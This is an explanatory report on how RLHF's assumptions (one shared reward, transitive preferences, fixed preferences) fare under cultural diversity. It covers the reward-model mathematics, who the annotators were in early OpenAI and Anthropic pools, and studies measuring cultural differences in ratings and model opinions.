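# Limits of RLHF under Cultural Diversity: Narrow Annotator Pools, Intransitive Preferences and Fixed Reward Models

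## What does RLHF assume about the people it learns from?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. For language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, these judgements are mostly comparisons, in which someone reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices, fit a scoring function to them, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well. The method suits goals that nobody can state as a rule for a program to check, such as making a condolence letter tactful.

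In 2017, before RLHF was used for chatbots, Paul Christiano and colleagues used it to train software agents to play Atari games, based on people's choices between clips of recorded play. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) traces the method from there to the first experiments on language models in 2019, OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, and ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained in nearly the same way as InstructGPT.

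RLHF gives users a model that suits them only if three assumptions hold. The annotators, whom developers pay or recruit to compare answers, must represent everyone else. Their preferences must fit a single consistent ranking, and that ranking must stay valid after training ends. Cultural diversity makes all three assumptions harder to satisfy, and the mathematics of the method shows where they can fail.

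### The procedure

Developers start from a base model, a network that has learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gave one of them, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied the right name and then ran on into the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and some calendar trivia. Training on example answers cures most of this. RLHF proper comes next:

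1. **Sample candidate answers.** The language model generates two or more answers to the same prompt. Generation involves chance, so the answers differ.
2. **Collect choices.** An annotator marks which answer is better. Some interfaces also ask how much better (Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used an eight-point scale in early work), but developers usually reduce the mark to a plain win or loss before training.
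3. **Fit a reward model.** This is a second network, usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. It learns to give chosen answers higher numbers than rejected ones.
4. **Train the language model.** The model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to a reference model, normally the version from just before this step.

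InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for the third step and 31,000 for the fourth. In the fourth step, all the feedback comes from the reward model instead of annotators, so the language model is rewarded for matching any mistakes the reward model makes about what people want.

A single comparison carries little information. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many different models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that politics changes and that the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer, but the record doesn't show whether this was because it was right, cautious or longer.

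### From choices to scores

To turn wins and losses into numbers, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers, $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\Delta$ is the gap between the two scores. The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, with $e \approx 2.718$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

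The probability that annotators pick one answer over another depends only on the gap between the two scores. With equal scores it is 50%. With a gap of 1 it is $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 1/1.368 = 0.731$, so annotators pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of these figures, so comparisons can reveal only differences in score, as Liu and colleagues point out. A high score means that annotators would probably have picked this answer over the alternatives, but it doesn't show that the answer is good, because the alternatives may all have been poor.

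The reward model's parameters, written $\theta$, come from minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the dataset of comparisons, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, $r_\theta$ the reward model's score, $\log$ the natural logarithm, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the dataset. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss for that comparison is 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the average loss.

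The last step then solves a second problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The language model in training is $\pi$, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Prompts come from a distribution $\rho$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the answers that $\pi$ produces. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers and grows as those probabilities diverge. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Without the penalty, the language model tends to drift toward odd answers that the reward model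 mistakenly scores highly.

The size of $\beta$ matters for minorities. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-training methods, give the exact solution of the problem:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best possible model and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that only two answers are possible, that the reference model gives them equally often, and that their scores differ by 1. At $\beta = 1$ the trained model gives the favoured answer 73% of the time, which is also the share of annotators who would choose it. At $\beta = 0.1$ it gives that answer 99.995% of the time. The reward model still holds a trace of the 27% who disagreed, but the answers no longer do.

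Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the language model directly to the recorded choices, without a separate reward model. It replaces the score in the Bradley–Terry formula with $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, so it rests on the same assumptions about people.

### Three assumptions in the formulas

**Everyone shares one score.** The score $r(x,y)$ depends on the prompt and the answer, but not on the person judging. If 70% of one population always prefer answer A and 30% always prefer B, while everyone in another population picks A seven times out of ten, the pooled choices look the same and the fitted gap between the two scores is about 0.85 in both cases. Yet a model that always gives A fails three in ten people in the first population every time, while it gives everyone in the second the answer they mildly favour. Raheja and Pochhi list differences between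 annotators among the ways in which real data break the Bradley–Terry assumption. They also cite a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot recover the hidden types of annotator behind them, which requires rankings of three or more answers. With several answers and divided groups, the fitted ranking tends to follow the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they win across all pairings. A developer could feed the annotator's country or values into the model along with the prompt, but standard RLHF does not do this.

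**The scores form a ranking.** If most annotators prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, A must score higher than B, and B higher than C. A then scores higher than C, so the model has to predict that most annotators prefer A to C. No set of scores can represent a cycle in which most annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The scores also determine the size of the predicted majority. If 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, each gap in score is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and the model predicts that 88% prefer A to C.

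If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 73% of the time and with equally many comparisons of each pair, the Bradley–Terry model fits best when all three scores are equal, because the score differences around a cycle must add up to zero. The reward model then predicts 50% for every pair and loses all three preferences. A group can produce a cycle even if each member's preferences are consistent, which voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle. Because the Bradley–Terry model predicts probabilities, it can account for annotators who occasionally pick the worse answer, but it can't represent a cycle in their underlying preferences.

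**RLHF assumes that preferences don't change.** The formulas have no time variable, so a choice from January counts as much in the loss as one from November, and $\theta$ stays fixed once fitting ends. Lambert traces this to the origins of reinforcement learning in control engineering, where the reward for a given action in a given state is fixed. But people's preferences drift, possibly even during a long session of comparing answers. Developers can collect new comparisons and fit again, as Meta did when it gathered data for its Llama 2 model in 14 rounds, but each new fit still treats preferences as fixed. Developers usually run new rounds for a technical reason, because comparisons seem to work best when they involve the current model's own answers.

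In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a single number can stand for a person's preferences if those preferences meet conditions such as transitivity. In *Lecture 8* of the course accompanying the textbook, Lambert says that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF. The textbook is milder, and calls the Bradley–Terry formula a useful approximation that often works well. These views are compatible, because every statistical model is false in some respect. A false assumption does harm only if people depart from it far enough, and systematically enough, to change what the trained model does, and whether they do has to be measured.

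### Measuring culture

Several studies of language models measure cultural difference using the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived these from the World Values Survey, which has polled people in more than a hundred countries about religion, family, politics and trust since 1981. They found that national averages on ten of the survey's questions vary mostly along two axes.

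The map's first axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. At the traditional end, people attach great importance to God, national pride and respect for authority, and reject abortion. The second axis runs from survival to self-expression values. Toward the survival end, people put economic and physical security first, report less trust in others and are less tolerant of homosexuality. Toward the self-expression end, they care more about having a say and are more willing to sign a petition. Sweden scores very high on both secular-rational and self-expression values. The United States also scores high on self-expression but is more traditional than most rich countries. Russia is fairly secular and close to the survival end. Researchers can ask a language model the same questions, place its answers on the map, and see which countries are nearby.

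A country's position on an axis is an average, which hides variation among its people. If half of them are at +2 and half at −2, the country is at 0, just as it would be if everyone were moderate. A model that matched the average of this divided country would match nobody in it. Averages hide differences by generation, religion, class and region, and people within one country commonly differ from each other more than national averages do. The axes also describe countries better than individuals, because answers that correlate across countries correlate more weakly across individuals. The survey asks about God and petitions, not chatbots, so we would need separate evidence to show that someone from a traditional society would prefer different chatbot responses.

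### How much human preference data is left

RLHF is now one of several training stages, so the criticism applies only where people's choices still shape the result. In mathematics and programming, developers increasingly use programs to check whether an answer is correct or code runs, and reward the language model accordingly. According to Lambert, most of the innovation in this phase of training has moved to such rewards. These rewards don't depend on annotators' taste, and a correct proof is correct for every user. In Lambert's account, preference training still handles style, tone and other qualities that are hard to quantify, which is also where one would expect cultures to differ.

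Even there, people do only part of the comparing. With AI feedback, a language model replaces the annotator. The best-known version is Anthropic's constitutional AI. Developers write a list of principles, a model reads two answers and one of the principles and picks the better answer, and training continues as before. Lambert puts the price of a single human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and that of a model's judgement at less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisier but less biased than AI data.

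This swap changes the assumptions above less than it might seem to. The choices still go into one score that doesn't account for who made them or when, and a single model's verdicts now replace those of many people. Whose values count now depends on who wrote the principles and whose preferences shaped the judging model. The same applies to rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a model uses to grade answers to a particular prompt. In one of Lambert's examples, the rubric for a museum exhibit requires exactly five artefacts, which anyone can count, and engaging language, which readers in different places may judge differently.

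The developers' own documents confirm the mixture but give little information about the proportions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, training after pretraining aims at the values in Claude's constitution, the company's written account of how the model should behave. Anthropic also still engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, lists synthetic data from earlier OpenAI models, users' interactions with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, and material from vendors and experienced professionals. It has no separate entry for comparisons between answers. These could fall under several of the listed headings, since ChatGPT has at times shown users two answers side by side and asked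 them to choose. In a safety overview of the same model, OpenAI reports alignment improvements ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to grading during reinforcement learning, which can be done by a person, a model or a program.

Makers of open models disclose more. According to Lambert, NVIDIA combined human preferences bought from the data firm Scale AI with AI feedback for its recent Nemotron models. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI used DPO for Olmo 3 in 2025. Lambert considers the balance between human and AI preference data unknown for the leading closed models, and adds that many in the industry regard their human data as a major advantage over competitors. That gives companies a reason to keep it private. Anthropic's passage on its crowd workers covers fair pay and safe working conditions but omits their number and countries.

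## Who are the annotators, and does culture change their judgements?

In 2022 both companies disclosed much more about their annotators. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the annotators for OpenAI's InstructGPT, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes those for an early Anthropic assistant. Both accounts are several model generations old, but they show what choices go into assembling a pool of annotators.

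### Two early pools

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data firm Scale AI. Applicants took a test in which they flagged sensitive text, meaning anything likely to stir strong negative feelings, and ranked several answers to the same prompt. OpenAI's researchers compared the results with their own and looked for about 75% agreement. Applicants also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded, looking for six out of seven. Finally, applicants named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire people by demographic background, so it used the question about cultural groups to get some variety.

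Most of the nineteen contractors who answered a voluntary survey were not American, contrary to a common assumption about who trains chatbots. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of respondents and Americans 17%. Seven other countries, including Albania, Uruguay and Zimbabwe, had one respondent each. About nine in ten respondents had a university degree, and three-quarters were under 35.

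The annotators' nationality is a poor guide to the standards they applied. Over 96% of the data was in English. Most of the prompts used for comparisons came from OpenAI's customers, and the first people on the customer waiting list were OpenAI employees. Researchers wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. While collecting training data, they told annotators to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, but they reversed that order for the final evaluations. In the evaluation instructions, they also asked annotators not to assume that "football" means the American game. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they trained the model on their own preferences as well as the annotators'.

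Anthropic recruited experienced US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to talk to its models and pick the better of two answers at each turn. It had also tried international workers and thought their data was considerably worse, but it relied on spot checks and did no systematic study. Roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data. Anthropic assessed these prolific workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, on the theory that people who write well also judge well. Those it kept, together with freelancers from Upwork, formed a group of about 30 "select" workers.

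Of the 28 select workers who answered a survey, 19 were white and one was Black. About 70% had a degree, and nobody was over 54. The published results don't include nationality. Bai and colleagues asked annotators to choose the more helpful and honest answer, warned them against rewarding invented facts, and otherwise let them decide what "helpful" meant. In separate sessions, annotators tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer. Anthropic's annotators therefore had more freedom than OpenAI's, but came from a narrower range of places.

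The two companies' 2026 documents give no such details, so outsiders can't use them to check whether today's pools resemble those of 2022.

### How often annotators agreed

OpenAI's annotators agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, where random choices would give 50%. If all comparisons were equally hard, each annotator would have picked the more popular answer about 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. Anthropic instead measured agreement between its researchers and its annotators, which was only about 63%.

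An agreement rate doesn't show why people disagree. They may hold different values, but they may also have misread an answer or faced two equally good ones, and some people contradict their own earlier choices. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), from an earlier OpenAI project, reports that researchers comparing summaries agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. Where they had discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time, so discussion could apparently resolve much of their disagreement. But summaries are relatively uncontroversial, and we shouldn't expect the same result for questions about abortion.

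OpenAI also tested whether InstructGPT had learned only the tastes of 40 particular people. It hired a second group from the same vendors but did not give them the screening test. These annotators agreed with each other slightly more often than the first group did (77.3%) and preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 about as often. In another experiment, the researchers divided their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of the left-out group with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the annotators they were trained on.

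So InstructGPT wasn't tuned to a handful of individuals. But the experiments don't show that it suited other cultures, because the same two companies supplied the new annotators, and because GPT-3 followed instructions so badly that almost anyone would have preferred InstructGPT. Because of cost, most comparisons in the training data also had only one annotator, so the data rarely show where people disagreed.

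### Does cultural background predict ratings?

To find out whether a different pool would judge differently, researchers need ratings from several cultures and information about who gave them. Few datasets have both. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched for safety datasets that record both where annotators come from and standard demographics such as age and gender. Eight of the 1,062 candidate records qualified. In most of them, annotators judged single items, for instance by rating how offensive a comment was or whether a generated image was safe, so the results bear more directly on what a model treats as harmful than on which of two harmless answers people prefer.

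Saakyan and colleagues assigned each annotator to one of the cultural zones that political scientists mark on the Inglehart–Welzel map. The zones reflect values and history more than geography, so the Philippines is in the Latin American zone. When a dataset offered a choice of country, they used the one where the annotator was born or had lived longest, because recent migrants may still hold the values of the country they left.

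They then fitted a multilevel regression, a statistical model that separates several sources of variation at once. An annotator may give high harm ratings because he is strict about everything, or because the items in front of him are vile. The regression starts from the average rating and adds an adjustment for each annotator's general strictness and another for how bad each item seems to everyone. On top of these it can add terms for age, gender and ethnicity, and for cultural zone:

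$$\text{rating}_{ij} = \beta_0 + \text{demographics}_i + \text{zone}_i + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $i$ is the annotator, $j$ the item, $\beta_0$ the baseline, $u_i$ the annotator's remaining strictness, $v_j$ the item's adjustment, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ the residual. For yes-or-no ratings, a logistic version serves the same purpose. If zone matters, adding it should improve the fit more than an irrelevant term would and reduce the variance of $u_i$, which measures the unexplained differences between annotators.

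In six of the eight datasets, cultural zone improved the predictions even after the regression accounted for age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity. The table shows the results of Saakyan and colleagues and a second measure that the next part explains.

| Dataset | What annotators judged | Drop in annotator variance when zone joins demographics | Items that one cultural group alone would find unsafe |
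|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in generated images | 18.5% | no shared items |
| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot conversations | 6.5% | 13.1% of 990 |
| D3 | Offensiveness of comments | 4.8% | 10.9% of 4,453 |
| Severity | Seriousness of kinds of harm | 3.2% | 3.0% of 66 |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 2.1% (not significant) | 11.1% of 9 |
| CREHate | Toxicity of posts | 1.1% | 11.1% of 1,562 |
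| PRISM | Conversations with chatbots | 1.1% | no shared items |
| DIVE | Safety of generated images | none | 13.9% of 887 |

The average drop is 4.6%. Without demographics in the regression, zone accounts for 5.1% of the variance between annotators. Age, gender and ethnicity together account for 5.3%, so where people come from is about as informative as those three traits, which developers record more often.

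Both numbers are small. Suppose annotators fell into two equally large cultural groups, strictness followed a bell curve in each, and group membership explained 5% of the variance. A random member of the stricter group would then be stricter than a random member of the other about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. The average also depends heavily on CulturalFrames, and without that dataset the average drop is 2.7%. Annotators from each culture in CulturalFrames rated their own set of images, so it is hard to tell whether the ratings differed because of the annotators or the images.

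About 95% of the differences in strictness are therefore between people in the same zone. A developer who hires three annotators from each region will mostly capture individual differences, and can't treat any of the three as representative of the region.

This regression can understate the effect of culture because its zone term applies the same shift to every item. If people in one zone are stricter than average about blasphemy and more relaxed than average about insults to homosexuals, the two tendencies cancel out and the term comes close to zero. Such disagreements show up only when each item is analysed separately.

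### Items that only one culture finds unsafe

For their second analysis, Saakyan and colleagues used the map's four quadrants (secular or traditional on one axis, survival or self-expression on the other) because the smaller zones had too few votes per item. They call an item culturally sensitive if a majority in exactly one quadrant would find it unsafe, so a developer who recruits nobody from that quadrant would label the item safe.

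Since each quadrant supplies only a few votes per item, they worked with probabilities. For item $i$ and quadrant $q$, they estimated from the votes the probability $H_{iq}$ that most people in the quadrant would call the item unsafe. They then calculated

$$S_{iq} = H_{iq}\prod_{q'\neq q}\big(1 - H_{iq'}\big)$$

which is the probability that quadrant $q$ objects while every other quadrant with enough votes does not. An item counts if this exceeds 0.5 for one quadrant. One example is an angry comment from D3 asking how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church will need "to wise up". None of eight annotators from secular, self-expression countries found it offensive, and all five from traditional, self-expression countries did. Those votes give $H$ values of 0.002 and 0.98, so between these two groups $S$ is 0.98.

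In most of the datasets, roughly 10% of items met this definition. In about half of these cases, the traditional, survival quadrant was the one that objected. A culture-blind pool that left out the objecting quadrant would have passed the item as safe in every case.

The 10% is a share of all items with usable votes from at least two quadrants, although Saakyan and colleagues describe it in their conclusion as a share of the unsafe items. It also depends on a low bar. Two "unsafe" votes out of three in one quadrant, against none out of three in another, give an $S$ of 0.64, and groups this small will sometimes split that way by chance. On most of the rating scales, any answer short of "completely safe" counted as unsafe. When the researchers raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, the share fell to about 3%. The 10% could also be too low, because the definition leaves out items that two quadrants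 find unsafe and two don't, and some datasets have no annotators from one or two quadrants. A share of a few per cent seems well supported, and 10% is possible.

Even a few per cent could matter in safety work. A model that handles 97% of requests well but deeply offends people on the rest has a problem, especially if it offends the same people every time.

### Whose feedback picks the winning model?

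Ratings of harm are only part of RLHF. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues studied which answers people like. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models in late 2023. Participants first answered a survey about themselves and how a chatbot should behave. They then held up to six conversations on subjects they chose: two on anything, two on something related to their values, and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They never learned which model had written which answer and, unlike OpenAI's contractors, had no guidelines on what makes a good one. Nearly 1,400 people completed this stage, producing 8,011 conversations.

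The sample is much broader than the early commercial pools, but it doesn't represent the world's population. All the participants spoke English and worked through Prolific, an online research platform. The British and American groups roughly match their countries' census figures for age, sex and ethnicity, but together they skew the dataset towards two Western countries. White and educated people are over-represented overall.

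Model rankings varied by participants' region. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, the smallest Llama 2 model fell seven places in Asia, and a model from the French company Mistral rose seven places in Africa. Some of this may be chance, because the top ten models also changed places a good deal when Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random. Rankings also varied by topic. Zephyr, an open model, did well in controversial conversations and poorly in ordinary ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. People in different regions brought up different topics, which may explain part of the regional differences in rankings. But people also disagreed when the topic was the same. Fourteen participants, seven religious and seven not, asked in almost identical words whether God exists, and their ratings of the answers differed.

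The most direct test of whose feedback counts was a simulation based on these ratings. Kirk and colleagues put a small panel "in the seat of power", let it choose the model with the highest average rating, and then looked at how well everyone else liked that model. They repeated this many times with different panels from the American sample, and again with the British one:

- **Small panels chose worse.** The fewer people on a representative panel (100, 50, 20 or 10), the likelier it was to pick a model that the population liked less.
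- **Panels of 100 American men chose worse for the country than representative panels of 100.** Whatever level of average satisfaction one asks for, the representative panels were at least as likely to reach it.
- **Panels of 100 white Americans did well on average and badly for the minority.** The population as a whole liked their choices at least as much as those of representative panels, but non-white participants liked them less.

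The last result matters most for RLHF because its training also optimizes for an average. A narrow pool can produce a good overall score while the people missing from it get worse results.

No panel could have pleased everyone, because even the most popular model among Americans came first only 45% of the time when it was one of the four on offer. In the other 55% of cases, the participant liked another answer at least as well. Still, 45% is far above the 25% expected by chance, and such a model might well beat each rival in a head-to-head vote.

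These simulations varied sex, ethnicity and age within one country. They show that a panel's make-up matters, but they don't measure the effect of national culture. They also cover only the choice among finished models, all now obsolete. Training a model on a panel's choices is a longer process, with more chances for the panel's preferences to get lost.

### Disagreement inside one country

If most variation lies within cultures, a single country should contain plenty of it. Malaysia is a good place to look because it has large Malay, Chinese and Indian communities and many indigenous peoples in the Bornean states of Sabah and Sarawak. Even its date of independence is defensible as either 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

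In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians from these communities to judge chatbot answers to 107 prompts. The subjects came from Malaysian online forums and podcasts and included religion, the national language and how to speak about Gaza at work. Each prompt had three answers from different models, and three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not. They could accept all three answers or none.

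On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), two or more answers were each accepted by at least two of the three participants. Chua and colleagues argue that RLHF measures the wrong thing in such cases, because it picks one winner when people find several answers good. In one example, a question about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a practical answer about office life. Two also accepted an answer about the tension between national identity and business habits, which would be discarded under a rule that keeps only the top answer.

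Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, each answer would have had a 72% chance of being accepted by at least two of three people, and about 80% of prompts would have had two or more such answers. The high acceptance rate therefore accounts for the 79%, which is not evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints. Chua and colleagues also didn't compare ethnic groups, and 20 participants would have been far too few to do so.

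The reward model in RLHF scores every answer rather than keeping only the best one, and two equally acceptable answers can receive almost equal scores. If the penalty in the next stage is weak (a small $\beta$), training can turn a modest gap in scores into a model that almost always gives the higher-scoring answer.

Their point about the format of the question is stronger. When annotators have to choose between two acceptable answers, the data don't show that the rejected one was acceptable too. The early commercial projects made this worse. OpenAI dropped ties when training its reward model, and Anthropic left out the comparisons in which annotators marked the weakest preference.

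Participants accepted between 1.3 and 2.7 of the three answers on average, although they saw different prompts. A national survey of young people, cited by Chua and colleagues, is better evidence of division. In 2024, the polling organisation Merdeka Center asked about the privileges that Malaysia reserves for Malays and other indigenous groups. In the whole sample, 49% supported the privileges and 48% preferred equal treatment. Among young Malays, 73% supported them, while 65% of respondents from Sabah and Sarawak wanted equal treatment. An annotation project that recruited all its Malaysian participants in Kuala Lumpur could easily miss people from Sabah and Sarawak, and a single Malaysian average would not represent either group's views.

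### Nationality or personal values?

Nationality may be the wrong basis for recruiting annotators. Saakyan and colleagues report that, in earlier studies, annotators' moral values and individual rating habits predicted safety judgements better than broad demographic categories did. The small share of variance that cultural zone explains also supports this view. If two annotators disagree about whether a joke is offensive, knowing how much each of them cares about loyalty, purity or fairness probably helps more than knowing that one is Egyptian and the other Brazilian.

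Culture can still matter, because growing up in Egypt may affect how someone rates a joke by shaping what she cares about. Her values would then predict her rating better than her country does, but a pool without Egyptians would still contain fewer people with those values. Country is also quicker and cheaper to record than each annotator's values, which is the reason Saakyan and colleagues give for using it. They recommend balancing pools by quadrant of the map as well as by age, gender and ethnicity.

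A questionnaire might not do much better. Before their conversations, PRISM's participants said how much it mattered to them that a chatbot be factual, creative, safe and so on. These statements correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring one answer to another. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the conversations, the models or the design of the task weakened the correlation. The questions were about chatbots and not about morality, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier studies, but it does show that people's stated principles can be a poor guide to what they pick.

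A developer can recruit annotators from different cultures to help catch items that only people in one region find unsafe, and also record something about each annotator's values to help explain the much larger differences that remain. Either approach requires many annotators from each place, which is expensive.

### Can a language model stand in for the missing annotators?

A language model's judgements cost much less than a person's, so researchers could ask a model to answer as a traditional Egyptian or a secular Swede would. Saakyan and colleagues tried this with about 7,100 items from three of their datasets. They trained two small models, DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B, on the human ratings, and instructed two others, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to play raters from each quadrant. Each model had to predict whether most people in a quadrant would find an item unsafe.

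The baseline was a trivial program that always answers "unsafe". The models beat it on two of the datasets, but not reliably on D3, the only one of the three with votes from all four quadrants. For two of those quadrants (secular with survival values, and traditional with self-expression values), every model did about as badly as the baseline or worse. Gemma, which is about nine times larger than DeBERTa, did not clearly do better.

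None of these was a leading model, and much stronger ones exist by late 2026, so the experiment doesn't show that AI can't do the task. However, *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies with similar results, in which language models agreed poorly with human annotators on culturally grounded judgements, particularly in languages with little training data. In one study of hateful memes in five languages, the models' judgements were closest to those of American annotators. If this holds more widely, replacing annotators with a model would bring back the narrow range of judgements that wider recruitment was meant to fix.

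Parrish and colleagues built their own test with people in six Asian countries and territories, and their examples show what an outsider can miss. In one, a user uploads a picture of a clock and asks whether to give it as a present. In Chinese, the phrase for giving a clock sounds almost like the one for attending a funeral, so the gift is taboo. Another involves packing an e-cigarette for a holiday, which is harmless in most places but illegal in Singapore. For a sample of the models' answers, three annotators who knew the local language and customs judged safety and cultural appropriateness separately. The team used these judgements as the standard for training an automated judge.

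Models may be more useful for deciding which items people should look at. Saakyan and colleagues trained the same two small models to tell culturally sensitive items from ones that every quadrant considers safe. On the F1 score, which combines how many sensitive items a model catches with how many of the items it flags are actually sensitive, Gemma reached 0.72 and DeBERTa 0.71. Calling everything sensitive would have scored about 0.67, and only Gemma's lead over that baseline was statistically significant. The gain is modest, and the models had to learn from human ratings in the same dataset, so a developer would have to pay annotators from all four quadrants to rate some items before saving money on the rest.

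## Does preference training narrow a model's cultural range?

People from different cultures judge chatbot answers somewhat differently, but this doesn't prove that a narrow pool of annotators narrows the model's cultural range. Pretraining text or example answers could have given the model a Western outlook before anyone expressed a preference, and the annotators' instructions could have shaped their choices. To find out which of these factors matters, researchers have to change one and keep the rest the same.

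| Possible cause | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Different base models, before any further training |
| Example answers | One base model before and after training on examples, or trained on two different sets of them |
| Annotators' choices | Copies of one model trained on different people's judgements of the same answers, under the same instructions |
| Instructions to annotators | Copies of one model trained on the choices of similar annotators who had different instructions |

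Many studies compare a base model with the finished chatbot, which shows only the combined effect of everything after pretraining. Comparing a model just before and just after preference training excludes the effect of earlier fine-tuning on example answers. It still can't separate the effect of the annotators' choices from the effects of the instructions they were given, the training algorithm and the candidate answers they chose from.

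The answer also depends on what "narrow" means. A model might favour American views by default but still describe Nigerian views well when asked, or it might have lost the ability to describe them well.

### Opinions before and after human feedback

The best-known early comparison is by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans and put them to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they recorded the probability that the model gave to each option and compared it with the answers of the public and of 60 demographic groups. Their score is

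$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W\big(D_m(q),\,D_g(q)\big)}{N_q - 1}\right)$$

where $Q$ is the set of questions, $N_q$ the number of options, $D_m(q)$ the model's distribution over them and $D_g(q)$ the group's. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of probability, multiplied by the number of steps it has to travel, that turns one distribution into the other. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

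Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all". Half of a group chooses the first and half the second, while the model always gives the first. Half of the model's probability has to move one step to match the group, so $W$ is 0.5 and the score is $1 - 0.5/3 = 0.83$. A model can therefore score 0.83 without ever giving the answer that half of the group chose, so small differences in this score can matter.

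OpenAI's base model davinci had an agreement score of 0.801 with Americans earning less than \$30,000 and 0.777 with those earning \$100,000 or more. The feedback-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.692 and 0.708. Agreement fell with both groups, but it fell further with the poorer one, leaving the newer model with a higher score for the richer group. Agreement also fell further with very conservative people, from 0.772 to 0.661, than with liberals, from 0.774 to 0.721.

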